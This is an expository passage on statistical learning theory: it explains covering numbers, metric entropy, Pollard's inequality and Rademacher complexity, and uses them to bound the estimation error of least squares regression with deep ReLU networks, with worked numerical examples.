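# Covering numbers and the estimation error of deep neural network regression

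## Regression with neural networks and the error to be bounded

The covering number of a class of functions is the smallest number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within a given distance of at least one of them. Statisticians use it to measure how rich the class is and to bound estimation error, the part of prediction error that arises because a model learns from a finite sample instead of the underlying distribution. Much of the statistical theory of deep neural networks since the late 2010s relies on such bounds.

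### The regression problem

Regression means predicting a number Y, the response, from a vector X of d input values. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, use the example of predicting a coffee's quality score, between 0 and 1, from six features such as acidity, price and roast level. The data are n pairs (X_1, Y_1), ..., (X_n, Y_n), which theorists assume to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every pair has the same distribution as (X, Y) and gives no information about the others. Petersen and Zech acknowledge that independence often fails in practice, since the coffees someone has tasted depend on personal preference and on what the local shop stocks.

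Two tasters may score the same coffee differently, so no function of X can predict Y perfectly. The natural target is the conditional mean

m(x) = E{Y | X = x},

known as the regression function. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, write the same model as Y = m(X) + noise, where the noise has mean zero for every value of X. An estimate m_n is a function computed from the n pairs, and the usual measure of its quality is the L2 error

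∫ |m_n(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx),

where P_X is the distribution of X. This is the mean squared distance between the estimate and m at a new input. It gives each input a weight according to how often that input turns up, which has a useful consequence. A buyer who never touches coffee below one euro has no data on cheap coffee and may predict its quality badly, but the same habit makes cheap coffee rare among future purchases, so the bad predictions hardly count.

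Nobody knows m, so the L2 error looks impossible to measure. A short calculation, set out by Kohler (2024), in *Statistical Theory for Deep Learning*, ties it to something that data can estimate. For any function f with E f(X)² finite, write

Y − f(X) = (Y − m(X)) + (m(X) − f(X)),

then square both sides and take expectations. The cross term is twice the expectation of (Y − m(X))(m(X) − f(X)). Once X is known, the factor m(X) − f(X) is a fixed number and Y − m(X) has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes. This leaves

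E|f(X) − Y|² = E|m(X) − Y|² + ∫ |f(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx).

No predictor can remove the noise term E|m(X) − Y|². The L2 error of f is therefore its excess expected squared loss, the amount by which its expected squared loss exceeds that of m. If the noise has variance 0.25 and f has an expected squared loss of 0.26, its L2 error is 0.01. For an estimate m_n, the same identity holds with the sample fixed and the expectation taken over a fresh pair (X, Y).

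### The network class and its weights

The estimates come from F(L, r), the class of fully connected ReLU networks with L hidden layers of r units each. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant and then applies σ(z) = max{z, 0}. Units in the first hidden layer take the d input values, and units in every later hidden layer take the r outputs of the layer before. The network's output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's r values. Networks in the class share this layout and differ in their weights.

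Each unit in the first hidden layer has d weights and a constant, which makes r(d+1) numbers for that layer. Each of the other L − 1 hidden layers has r(r+1), and the output adds r more. The total is

W = r + (L−1)r(r+1) + r(d+1).

The running example is a network with d = 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 50 units, so

W = 50 + 2·50·51 + 50·11 = 50 + 5,100 + 550 = 5,700.

The network's weights lie in [−1, 1], its inputs in [0, 1]^10 and its responses in [−1, 1], and the sample has n = 1,000,000 pairs, about 175 for every weight. Some authors, including Shi and colleagues, also add a constant to the output, which gives the same network 5,701 parameters instead of 5,700. W grows roughly like L·r², so width affects it more than depth does. Doubling the depth to six layers raises W to 13,350, while doubling the width to 100 units raises it to 21,400.

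### Least squares and truncation

The least squares estimate is the function in the class with the smallest training loss, which is the average squared error on the sample,

(1/n) Σ |f(X_i) − Y_i|².

Exact minimisation of the training loss is an idealisation for neural networks. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, and Kohler, Krzyżak and Molinero Römer (2026) point out in *Learning of deep neural network regression estimates using gradient descent with pruning* that no one can minimise it exactly in practice. Practitioners run gradient descent from a random start, and any gap between the loss it reaches and the minimum adds an optimisation error.

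Theorists usually clip the output of the fitted network as well. Suppose |Y| ≤ β for some known β. The truncation operator

T_β z = max{min{z, β}, −β}

leaves z alone when it lies in [−β, β] and otherwise moves it to the nearer end. Truncation never hurts. If the network outputs 1.7 and the response cannot exceed 1, then 1 is closer to the response than 1.7 was, whatever the response turns out to be. Since m is a mean of values in [−β, β], it lies in that interval too, so truncation cannot raise the L2 error either. In return the L2 error can never exceed 4β², which is 4 in the running example, and the squared loss on any single pair stays between 0 and 4β². The probability inequalities behind the bounds need that limit.

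A truncated ReLU network is itself a ReLU network with one more hidden layer, because truncation can be written with four ReLU units as σ(z) − σ(−z) − σ(z−β) + σ(−z−β) (Yang, 2024, *On the optimal approximation of Sobolev and Besov functions*). The assumption of a bounded response can be relaxed. Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected very deep neural network regression estimates*, allow unbounded responses as long as m is bounded and E exp(c·Y²) is finite for some c > 0, a condition that normally distributed noise satisfies. They truncate at a level proportional to log n, which introduces a factor of (log n)² into the error bound.

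### Approximation error and estimation error

An estimate from a class F can miss m for two unrelated reasons. The class may contain nothing close to m. The smallest possible L2 error in the class,

inf over f in F of ∫ |f(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx),

is the approximation error. Whatever the estimate loses beyond that is the estimation error, which Kohler and Krzyżak (2025), in *Statistically guided deep learning*, trace to the use of the average loss on the sample in place of the expected loss.

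The approximation error is easy to compute in a small case. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let m(x) = x², and let the class consist of the functions aσ(x) + bσ(x − ½) with a and b free. Setting a = ½ and b = 1 gives the function that joins the points of the curve at 0, ½ and 1 by straight lines. By a formula in Shi and colleagues, such an interpolant on a grid of 2^k equal cells differs from x² by at most 2^(−2(k+1)), which is 1/16 for these two cells. The mean squared distance is smallest at a = 11/28 and b = 8/7, and its value there, 1/1680 or about 0.0006, is the approximation error of the class. More data will not reduce this error, but a finer grid will. With 32 cells, the largest gap between the interpolant and x² is 1/4,096.

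If Y is instead X² plus or minus ½, with the sign decided by a fair coin, least squares has to estimate a and b from noisy responses and gets them slightly wrong. By the classical formula for linear least squares, the resulting estimation error is about the number of free coefficients times the noise variance, divided by n, which here is 2 · ¼ / n. With 100 observations this is about 0.005, eight times the approximation error; with a million it is negligible. The 32-cell class has 32 coefficients, so its estimation error at n = 1,000 is about 0.008. The two-unit class has a total error of only about 0.0011 at the same n, so the richer class does worse even though it approximates X² almost perfectly.

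This formula relies on the model being linear in a and b. In a deep network, the weights inside the layers are also free parameters, and the output is not linear in them, so no comparable formula is available. Statisticians have to bound the estimation error another way.

### Why one function at a time is not enough

Kohler shows that the training loss of m_n, the truncated least squares fit, is easy to bound. By definition, the least squares fit has a training loss no larger than that of any other function in F, and truncation cannot increase it. For any fixed f in F, the training loss averaged over samples equals the expected loss. So the training loss of m_n is, on average, no larger than the smallest expected loss in F. It remains to bound how far the expected loss of m_n lies above its training loss.

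For a function chosen before anyone sees the data, that distance is small. The squared errors on the n training points are independent and their average has the expected loss as its mean, so the average converges to the expected loss by the law of large numbers. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded variables differs from its mean by more than a given amount. In the running example, each squared error lies between 0 and 4, and the probability that training loss and expected loss differ by more than 0.01 is at most 2·exp(−12.5), less than one in 100,000.

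The argument fails for m_n because m_n depends on all the data. Its n squared errors are no longer independent, and m_n was chosen because they were small. Suppose [0, 1] is divided into ten cells and Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of X, so that m is zero everywhere. The class contains the zero function and the 1,024 functions that are constant on each cell with value +1 or −1. Suppose also that the sample has ten pairs, one in each cell. Any one of the 1,024 functions, fixed in advance, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten responses, but some function in the class always matches them, and least squares selects it. Its training loss is 0. On new data it is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its expected loss is 2, compared with 1 for the zero function.

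The remedy is to stop asking which function least squares will pick and to control the deviation for all of them together. Whatever m_n turns out to be, it lies in the truncated class T_βF, so its deviation is at most the largest deviation in that class. Combined with the easy half of the argument, this gives

Let (X, Y), (X_1, Y_1), ..., (X_n, Y_n) be i.i.d. with |Y| ≤ β almost surely, and let m(x) = E[Y | X = x] be the regression function. The estimator m_n is obtained by minimizing the empirical L2 risk (1/n) Σ |f(X_i) − Y_i|² over a class F of neural networks and truncating the minimizer to [−β, β]. If T_βF denotes the class of networks in F truncated in this way, the expected L2 error satisfies E ∫ |m_n(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx) ≤ inf over f in F of ∫ |f(x) − m(x)|² P_X(dx) + E sup over f in T_βF of { E|f(X) − Y|² − (1/n) Σ |f(X_i) − Y_i|² }. The first term on the right is the approximation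 error, and the second bounds the estimation error.

The supremum is the uniform deviation. Petersen and Zech prove a version that holds for every sample, not only on average, but has an extra factor of two. The factor appears because their proof compares m_n with the best function in the class and has to bound a deviation for each.

Another advantage of taking the supremum over the class is that the bound on the gap between expected loss and training loss holds however the network was fitted. It therefore applies to a network found by gradient descent, provided the network belongs to the class. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to minimise the training loss, however, and this introduces the optimisation error. A small training loss does not guarantee a good estimate either. Kohler and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Kohler and Krzyżak that networks with more weights than data can come close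 to the minimal training loss and still not estimate m at the best possible rate.

### Generalisation error

Terminology in this literature varies. Generalisation error here means the gap between the expected loss and the training loss of the fitted function. Petersen and Zech use the term for the uniform deviation, while *On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks* (2024) calls the entire L2 error "estimation error" and splits it into generalisation and approximation error.

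A large generalisation error does not imply a large estimation error. In the coin example, the fitted function has a generalisation error of 2 − 0 = 2. Its L2 error is 1, all of which is estimation error because the class contains m = 0. If the zero function is removed from the class, least squares picks the same function and the generalisation error is still 2. But every remaining function has an L2 error of 1, so the approximation error is 1 and the estimation error is 0. A small uniform deviation rules out both a large generalisation error and, on average over samples, a large estimation error, which is why theorists concentrate on it.

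For one fixed function in the running example, a deviation of 0.01 is already very unlikely. But the class F(3, 50) contains infinitely many functions, so summing their failure probabilities gives no useful bound, and we have to replace the class with a finite approximation, such as a cover. How large is the uniform deviation over a whole class of networks, and how does it change with the depth L, the width r and the sample size n?

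## Covering numbers on a fixed set of sample points

The number of functions needed to cover a class depends on the distance measure and on the inputs at which one compares the functions. In regression theory, one usually compares them only at the sample points.

### Distances and covers

Fix n inputs x_1, ..., x_n. For two functions f and g, let a_i = |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| be the gap between them at the i-th input. Three distances are in common use:

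- the L1 distance, (1/n) Σ a_i, which is the average gap;
- the L2 distance, √((1/n) Σ a_i²), which gives large gaps more weight;
- the max distance, max a_i, which is the largest gap.

If f and g agree at 99 of 100 sample points and differ by 1 at the last, their L1 distance is 0.01, their L2 distance is 0.1 and their max distance is 1. All three distances depend only on the functions' values at the sample points, so two different functions can be at distance zero. Lecture notes from UC San Diego therefore call the L2 version a pseudometric rather than a metric.

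Two other distances do not depend on the sample. The L2(P) distance, √(∫ |f(x) − g(x)|² P(dx)), averages over a distribution P instead of over n points. The L2 error of an estimate is the square of its L2(P_X) distance from m. The sup norm distance is the supremum of |f(x) − g(x)| over the whole input domain.

An ε-cover of a class F is a finite set of functions g_1, ..., g_N such that every f in F is within ε of at least one g_j. The covering number is the size of the smallest ε-cover, or infinity if none exists. When distance is measured on sample points x_1, ..., x_n, the covering number is written N_p(ε, F, x_1..x_n), or N_p(ε) for short, where p = 1, 2 or max specifies the distance.

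Definitions vary slightly. "Within ε" here means at a distance of at most ε, while Kohler requires strictly less than ε. Kohler also lets the g_j lie outside F, whereas Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, require them to belong to F. Requiring membership in F changes ε by at most a factor of two, because any g_j outside F can be replaced by a member of F within ε of it, and everything within ε of g_j is within 2ε of the replacement.

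The logarithm of a covering number is called the metric entropy. It is the natural quantity to track because a union bound adds up failure probabilities, each of which is exponentially small by Hoeffding's inequality. In the running example, the bound for a deviation of 0.01 is 2·exp(−12.5) for one function and 2N·exp(−12.5) for N fixed functions. The latter is below 1 as long as N is less than about 134,000, or log N is less than 11.8. For a deviation of 0.1, the bound for N functions is 2N·exp(−1,250), so log N can be as large as 1,249.

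### How the distances compare

The three sample distances always come in the same order. The average of the a_i² minus the square of the average of the a_i is a variance, so it cannot be negative, and the L1 distance is at most the L2 distance. The average of the a_i² is at most the largest a_i², so the L2 distance is at most the max distance. An ε-cover in max distance is therefore also an ε-cover in L2 distance, and an ε-cover in L2 distance is also one in L1 distance. For the smallest covers this gives

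N_1(ε) ≤ N_2(ε) ≤ N_max(ε).

Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026) note in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* that the order is the reverse of the usual one for vectors. Without the factor 1/n, the sum of the gaps would be the largest of the three quantities and the maximum the smallest.

The sup norm distance between two functions is at least as large as their maximum distance on any sample and their L2(P) distance for any P, so a sup norm cover is also a cover of the same radius in each of these distances. Many proofs for neural networks use sup norm covers for this reason. L2 distance suits chaining because the L2 length of a vector determines the variance of the sum of its entries after each is multiplied by an independent random sign.

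### Packings

An ε-packing of F is a set of functions in F that are pairwise more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest one. In any of these distances,

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

For the left inequality, take a 2ε-packing and any ε-cover. Each function in the packing is within ε of some function in the cover. No two functions in the packing can be within ε of the same function in the cover, because they would then be within 2ε of each other by the triangle inequality. So the cover has at least as many functions as the packing.

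For the right inequality, take a largest possible ε-packing. Every f in F is within ε of some member of the packing, since otherwise adding f would give a larger packing. The packing is therefore an ε-cover.

Packings are mainly useful for proving lower bounds on covering numbers. A single cover gives an upper bound, but a lower bound has to rule out every smaller cover, which a large set of functions far apart from each other does. Some authors, including Alon and colleagues, count disjoint balls of radius ε instead of separated functions, which changes some of the radii by a factor of two.

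### A class with no finite cover in sup norm

Let F consist of the functions

f_w(x) = min(1, wx), x in [0, 1], w ≥ 0.

Each function rises in a straight line with slope w until it reaches 1, and then stays there. The class has a single parameter, w, but w has no upper bound.

In sup norm, the covering number N(ε) is infinite for every ε below 1/2. At x = 1/(2w), f_w equals 1/2 and f_2w equals 1, so for w ≥ 1 the two functions are 1/2 apart. Any two functions in the sequence f_1, f_2, f_4, f_8, ... are at least that far apart, so M(2ε), and therefore N(ε), is infinite for every ε below 1/4. If the slopes instead grow by a factor of 1,000 at each step, the functions are at least 0.999 apart. Larger factors bring the distance as close to 1 as we like, which extends the result to every ε below 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the constant function 1/2 is a cover by itself.

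On n sample points, however, about 1/(2ε) functions suffice for an ε-cover in L1 distance, because the functions increase with w. If w < v, then f_w(x_i) ≤ f_v(x_i) at every point, so the L1 distance between f_w and f_v is A(v) − A(w), where A(w) is the average of f_w(x_1), ..., f_w(x_n). Since A(w) rises continuously from 0 to at most 1, the class behaves in L1 distance like an interval of length at most 1. Functions whose averages are ε, 3ε, 5ε and so on therefore form an ε-cover.

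The gaps a_i never exceed 1, so a_i² ≤ a_i, and the squared L2 distance is at most the L1 distance. An L1 cover at radius ε² is therefore an L2 cover at radius ε, which takes about 1/(2ε²) functions. Neither the L1 nor the L2 number depends on n or on where the points lie. The same argument with an average over P instead of over the sample gives the same bounds in L1(P) and L2(P).

The max distance does depend on n. The largest gap is at most the sum of all the gaps, which is n times the L1 distance, so an L1 cover at radius ε/n is a max cover at radius ε. With ε = 0.05 and n = 1,000,000, the bounds are:

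| Distance | Upper bound on the covering number | Value | Metric entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on the sample | 1/(2ε) | 10 | 2.3 |
| L2 on the sample | 1/(2ε²) | 200 | 5.3 |
| max on the sample | n/(2ε) | 10,000,000 | 16.1 |
| sup norm | none | infinite | infinite |

Bounded convex functions on a cube behave similarly. Their sup norm covering numbers are infinite if nothing limits their slopes, but *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (2012) proves that their L_p covering numbers are finite for every finite p ≥ 1. In both classes, the difference comes from steep stretches that occupy very little of the domain, which barely affect an average but count in full toward a supremum.

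### Dependence on the sample

A covering number on sample points depends on those points. If all n inputs coincide, for example, a class with values in [−β, β] needs at most about β/ε functions to cover it in any of the three distances, however complicated the class is.

The functions f_w(x) = min(1, wx) show a less extreme version of this in L2 distance. Suppose first that many points are evenly spaced on [0, 1]. As w goes from 0 to infinity, f_w traces a curve whose L2 length is close to √3, or 1.73, so 18 functions spaced along the curve are enough for a cover at ε = 0.05.

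If the points are instead x_i = 1000^(−i), the function f_w with w = 1/x_k equals 1 at the first k points and at most 0.001 at the others. Two such functions with indices j < k therefore differ by at least 0.999 at k − j points, so their L2 distance is at least 0.999·√((k − j)/n). Taking indices slightly more than n/100 apart and including the zero function gives 100 functions that are pairwise more than 0.1 apart, so any cover at ε = 0.05 needs at least 100 functions. The upper bound of 200 is therefore at most twice the covering number for the worst placement, but more than ten times the covering number for evenly spaced points.

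The same placement shows why bounds on covering numbers in max distance must depend on n. Any two of these n + 1 functions, including the zero function, are at least 0.999 apart in max distance, so N_max(0.05) is at least n + 1.

The covering number depends on the random sample, so a theorem about the L2 error has to use a fixed quantity in its place. Kohler presents both standard choices. Pollard's 1984 inequality uses the expected covering number, E N_1(ε, G, Z_1..Z_n), for the random points Z_1, ..., Z_n. The 1996 inequality of Lee, Bartlett and Williamson uses the supremum of the covering number over all placements of n points. The expectation is never larger than the supremum, but it depends on the unknown distribution of X. The supremum works for every distribution, though it may be far too pessimistic for the actual one. Bounds for neural networks nearly always use the supremum, because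 the available arguments bound the covering number for every placement at once.

### Growth with the number of points

For a class with values in [−β, β], covering numbers on n points are always finite. About β/ε intervals of length 2ε cover the range at each point, so about (β/ε)^n functions suffice even in max distance. This bound is useless for statistics because its logarithm is proportional to n, as is the exponent in Hoeffding's inequality. A larger sample therefore doesn't help control small deviations.

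A class with few parameters can still have large covering numbers. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, discuss the three-parameter class of functions θ_1·cos(θ_2·cos(⌊θ_3·x⌋)), where ⌊z⌋ is z rounded down to an integer. This class comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1]. Even with θ_1 = 1, so that all values lie in [−1, 1], the functions come arbitrarily close to every possible vector of values in [−1, 1] at any n distinct points. At ε = 0.1, a cover therefore needs 10^n functions in max distance and, by comparing volumes, more than 3.6^n in L1 distance.

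Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed in 1981 that averages over the sample converge to expectations uniformly over the class if and only if the covering numbers N on the sample grow more slowly than exponentially in the sample size n (recalled in Devale, Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2025, *Uniform Convergence Beyond Glivenko-Cantelli*). Equivalently, the metric entropy log N divided by n must go to zero.

In *Scale-Sensitive Shattering*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) define the covering number in max distance as the smallest N that suffices for every sequence of n points. They prove that, for a bounded class and a fixed ε, the entropy (the logarithm of this number) grows either in proportion to n or no faster than (log n)², except at a borderline value of ε, where either can happen. For the functions min(1, wx), the entropy is at most log(n/(2ε)), so multiplying the sample size by 1,000 adds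 only 6.9 to the bound.

### Parametric classes and smoothness classes

Covering numbers also depend on ε, and the classes that matter for regression fall into two groups according to how fast their entropy grows as ε shrinks. In a parametric class, where W numbers determine the function, the entropy grows like W·log(1/ε). In a class restricted only by smoothness, it grows like a power of 1/ε.

The parametric rate comes from comparing volumes. MIT OpenCourseWare's *VC subgraph classes of functions. Packing and covering numbers* contains the calculation for a ball of radius 1 in W dimensions. Take a largest ε-packing of the ball, with ε ≤ 1. Balls of radius ε/2 around its members do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Volume scales with the W-th power of the radius, so the packing has at most

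((1 + ε/2)/(ε/2))^W ≤ (3/ε)^W

members, and the packing inequality gives an entropy of at most W·log(3/ε). The argument works for any norm, including the max norm, whose unit ball is the cube [−1, 1]^W. For the 5,700 weights of the running example, the bound is about 19,400 at ε = 0.1, and halving ε adds about 3,950.

This is the entropy of the set of weight vectors. If a change of δ in the weights changes the function by at most K·δ, a cover of the weights at radius ε/K gives a cover of the functions at radius ε, with entropy at most W·log(3K/ε). This sup norm argument fails for the class of functions min(1, wx), which has K = 1, because w ranges over an infinite interval. If w is limited to [0, B], the argument works, and about B/(2ε) evenly spaced values of w suffice. Ou and Bölcskei proved that deep ReLU networks with bounded weights are also of the parametric type, with a K that grows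 exponentially with depth.

For the smoothness type, consider the 1-Lipschitz functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1], which satisfy |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ |x − y| for all x and y. Let 1/ε be an integer and divide [0, 1] into 1/ε steps of length ε. Every function g in the cover starts at one of the values ε, 3ε, 5ε, ... and goes either up or down with slope 1 on each step. To approximate a given f, choose a starting value within ε of f(0). Then, on each step, go up if the value of f at the end of the step is at least the value of g at the start, and go down otherwise.

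This keeps g within ε of f everywhere. If the gap is at most ε when a step begins, then the value of f at the end of the step is within 2ε of the value of g at the start, since f changes by at most ε. Moving g by ε towards that value leaves a gap of at most ε. During a step where g goes up, f cannot rise faster than g, so f − g never increases and stays between its values at the two ends of the step. The same holds with signs reversed when g goes down.

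About 1/(2ε) starting values and two choices on each of 1/ε steps make (1/(2ε))·2^(1/ε) functions, with entropy

(1/ε)·log 2 + log(1/(2ε)).

At ε = 0.1 the cover has 5·2^10 = 5,120 functions. Three bits are enough to record a function's starting value, and ten more record its ups and downs. Mao and Xu interpret metric entropy this way, as the number of bits needed to describe any member of the class to a given accuracy.

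No other cover does much better. If we divide [0, 1] into K equal cells and, starting from the constant 1/2, add a triangular bump with slopes 1 and −1 on each cell, pointing either up or down, we get 2^K Lipschitz functions. Any two of them differ by 1/K in the middle of some cell, so a cover with ε just below 1/(2K) needs at least 2^K functions. The entropy is therefore at least about (log 2)/(2ε), half the upper bound from the cover above.

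In d dimensions the number of cells is of order ε^(−d), and the entropy grows at the same rate. *Generative modeling for the bootstrap* (2026) contains the upper bound C·ε^(−d), taken from a textbook by van der Vaart and Wellner. The constant can be large. For functions on [0, 1]^d that are zero at the origin, lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give a bound of order (4√d/ε)^d, which is about 10^21 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. Halving ε multiplies ε^(−10) by 1,024, whereas in a parametric class it adds only W·log 2 to the entropy. Additional smoothness slows the growth. Functions with s square-integrable derivatives have an L2 entropy of order ε^(−d/s), by a result of Birman and Solomyak that Mao and Xu quote.

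The entropy of the Lipschitz functions on the cube [0, 1]^d, about ε^(−d), is the exponential of the entropy of the cube itself, about d·log(1/ε). A Lipschitz function can vary almost independently in each small cell of the cube, so describing it takes about one bit per cell, whereas describing a point only requires identifying one cell. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) gives a general version, in which the Lipschitz functions on any compact metric space have exponentially larger entropy than the space itself.

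### Kolmogorov's ε-entropy

According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Andrey Kolmogorov defined the ε-entropy of a set in 1956 as the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of points such that every point of the set is within ε of at least one of them. He took the idea from information theory. The term "ε-capacity", for the logarithm of the packing number, dates from the same period, and "metric entropy" is a later synonym for ε-entropy.

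Kolmogorov wanted to know whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables, a question closely connected with Hilbert's thirteenth problem. An entropy argument shows that no formula combining a fixed number of Lipschitz functions of two variables, all with the same Lipschitz constant, can express every Lipschitz function of three variables. Covers of the components combine into a cover of everything the formula can express, so its entropy is only of order ε^(−2), while Lipschitz functions of three variables have entropy of order ε^(−3), which is larger for small ε. The argument does not apply to components that are merely continuous, because the class of all continuous functions with values in [0, 1] has no finite sup norm cover for small ε. Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved that the representation is possible with such components.

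## From a finite cover to a bound that holds for the whole class

A finite cover reduces the uniform deviation to the deviations of finitely many functions, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds each of them. Let G be a class of functions with values in [0, B], and let Z_1, ..., Z_n be i.i.d. copies of Z. In regression, Z is the pair (X, Y), and G contains the squared losses g(x, y) = |f(x) − y|² of the truncated networks f in T_βF, so B = 4β². The losses of two truncated networks f and h differ by at most 4β·|f(x) − h(x)|, so a cover of the networks at radius ε/(4β) gives a cover of the losses at radius ε.

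Suppose every g in G lies within ε/4, in sup norm, of some member of a cover of size N. The sample average and expectation of g then each lie within ε/4 of the member's, so if g's differ by more than ε, the member's differ by more than ε/2. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the N members is at most 2N·exp(−nε²/(2B²)).

A cover on the sample points does not allow this, because two functions that are close at Z_1, ..., Z_n have close sample averages but can differ everywhere else, so their expectations may not be close. It is still worth finding an argument that works with such covers, because they can be finite when sup norm covers are not. For example, the class of functions min(1, wx) has no finite sup norm cover at small radii, but ten of its functions cover it at radius 0.05 in L1 distance on any sample.

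### Pollard's inequality

Pollard's 1984 inequality needs only L1 covers on the sample. For every n and every ε > 0,

P{ sup over g in G of |(1/n) Σ g(Z_i) − E g(Z)| > ε } ≤ 8·E[N_1(ε/8, G, Z_1..Z_n)]·exp(−nε²/(128B²)).

Kohler proves it in four steps.

**Ghost sample.** Draw a second sample Z'_1, ..., Z'_n from the same distribution, independent of the first. Suppose some function in G has a deviation above ε on the first sample, and call it g*. Once the first sample is fixed, g* is a fixed function, so its average over the ghost sample is probably close to its expectation. A function with values in [0, B] has variance at most B²/4. By Chebyshev's inequality, the ghost average misses the expectation by more than ε/2 with probability at most B²/(nε²), which is at most 1/2 when n ≥ 2B²/ε². So whenever a deviation above ε occurs, there is at least an even chance that the two sample averages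 of g* are more than ε/2 apart. This gives

P{deviation above ε} ≤ 2·P{ sup over g of |(1/n) Σ (g(Z_i) − g(Z'_i))| > ε/2 }.

The right-hand side depends on g only through its values at 2n points, not through its expectation. For smaller n the theorem holds trivially because its bound exceeds 1.

**Random signs.** Z_i and Z'_i have the same distribution, so swapping them leaves all probabilities unchanged and only reverses the sign of g(Z_i) − g(Z'_i). We swap each pair independently with probability 1/2, and let U_i be −1 if the pair is swapped and +1 otherwise. The supremum of |(1/n) Σ U_i (g(Z_i) − g(Z'_i))| then has the same distribution as it did without the signs. If it exceeds ε/2, then for some g the signed average (1/n) Σ U_i g(·) must exceed ε/4 in absolute value on at least one of the two samples. This is equally likely for each sample, so a union bound adds another factor of 2,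 and the ghost sample is no longer needed.

**Conditioning and covering.** Fix the points at Z_1 = z_1, ..., Z_n = z_n, so that only the signs are random. The signed average of g depends on g only through the n numbers g(z_1), ..., g(z_n), and the signed averages of g and h differ by at most their L1 distance on the sample. Take a smallest cover of G at radius ε/8 in this distance. If some g in G has a signed average above ε/4, then some member of the cover has one above ε/8.

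For a fixed member h of the cover, the terms U_i h(z_i) are independent, have mean zero and lie in [−B, B]. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average exceeds ε/8 in absolute value is at most 2·exp(−nε²/(128B²)). Taking a union bound over the N_1(ε/8) members and averaging over the random points completes the proof.

| Step | Deviation still to rule out | Factor in the probability |
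|---|---|---|
| Ghost sample | ε/2 | 2 |
| Random signs | ε/4 | 2 |
| L1 cover on the sample | ε/8 | N_1(ε/8) |
| Hoeffding's inequality | none | 2·exp(−nε²/(128B²)) |

The factors of 2 hardly matter. The bound weakens mainly because the threshold shrinks, and Hoeffding's exponent contains the square of the threshold. Reducing ε to ε/8 divides the exponent by 64, and the signs divide it by another 4 because they double the range of each term. For a deviation of 0.1 in the running example, the union bound over N functions fixed in advance allows log N up to 1,249, whereas Pollard's inequality allows it only up to 2.8.

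The bound can be small for classes with small covers. For example, the functions min(1, wx) have B = 1 and L1 covers of about 4/ε members at radius ε/8. With n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 8·80·exp(−19.5), or about two in a million. So the sample averages of all these functions, of which there are infinitely many, are almost certainly within 0.05 of their expectations.

### Rademacher complexity

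After symmetrisation, which is the name for the first two steps together, the only quantity left to bound is the largest signed average. Its expected value is the Rademacher complexity of the class,

R(G) = E sup over g in G of (1/n) Σ U_i g(Z_i).

Averaging over the signs with the points fixed gives the empirical Rademacher complexity. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* interprets it as how strongly some function in the class can correlate with a noise sequence of length n. A class that can match any pattern of random signs can also fit noise in the responses.

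R(G) is easy to calculate for the ten-cell class from the coin example, which contains the 1,024 functions that are +1 or −1 on each of ten cells. With one sample point per cell, each sign pattern is matched by some function in the class, so the empirical Rademacher complexity is 1, the largest possible value. With 100 points per cell, the best function takes the majority sign on each cell. Its signed average on a cell is the absolute value of an average of 100 random signs, about 0.08 in expectation, so the complexity is about 0.08. With V cells and n points spread evenly over them, it is about 0.8·√(V/n).

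Symmetrisation is cheaper for the expected deviation than for its probability. The expectation E g(Z) is the mean of the ghost average, and the supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum. Inserting the signs and separating the two samples then gives

E sup over g of { E g(Z) − (1/n) Σ g(Z_i) } ≤ 2R(G).

If G is the class of squared losses, the left-hand side bounds the expected estimation error of least squares, which is therefore at most 2R(G).

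Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked the version with absolute values in the proof assistant Lean. They also dealt with measurability, which Kohler leaves aside. The supremum of uncountably many random variables need not be measurable, and then its probabilities are undefined. If the index set is separable (it has a countable dense subset) and g(z) is continuous in the index for each z, the supremum equals the one over a countable dense subset, so it is measurable. This covers ReLU networks, whose output is continuous in their weights.

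The bound on the expectation also leads to one that holds with high probability. If all functions in G are at most b in absolute value, replacing one data point changes the uniform deviation by at most 2b/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function with this property, then yields

P{ deviation ≥ 2R(G) + ε } ≤ exp(−nε²/(2b²)),

where R(G) now includes absolute values. In the running example b = 4, and the probability of exceeding 2R(G) by 0.02 is below one in 100,000. This holds however large the class is. The size of the class enters only through R(G).

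The bound of 2R(G) on the deviation is also fairly tight. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* compares 2R(G) with the expected value of the largest difference between a function's averages on the two halves of the sample. The two quantities differ by at most 4√(2/n) if the functions take values in [−1, 1] and the class contains −g whenever it contains g.

### Sub-Gaussian increments

The third step of Pollard's proof bounds the difference between two signed averages by the L1 distance between the functions. This is the worst case over all sign patterns, and for some pairs of functions most patterns give a much smaller difference. For example, if two functions differ by 0.01 at each of 100 sample points, their L1 distance is 0.01, but the signs largely cancel and the signed averages typically differ by only about 0.001. If the functions instead differ by 1 at one point and agree at the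 rest, their L1 distance is again 0.01, but nothing cancels and the signed averages always differ by 0.01. The L2 distance is 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and dividing it by √n = 10 gives the typical difference in both.

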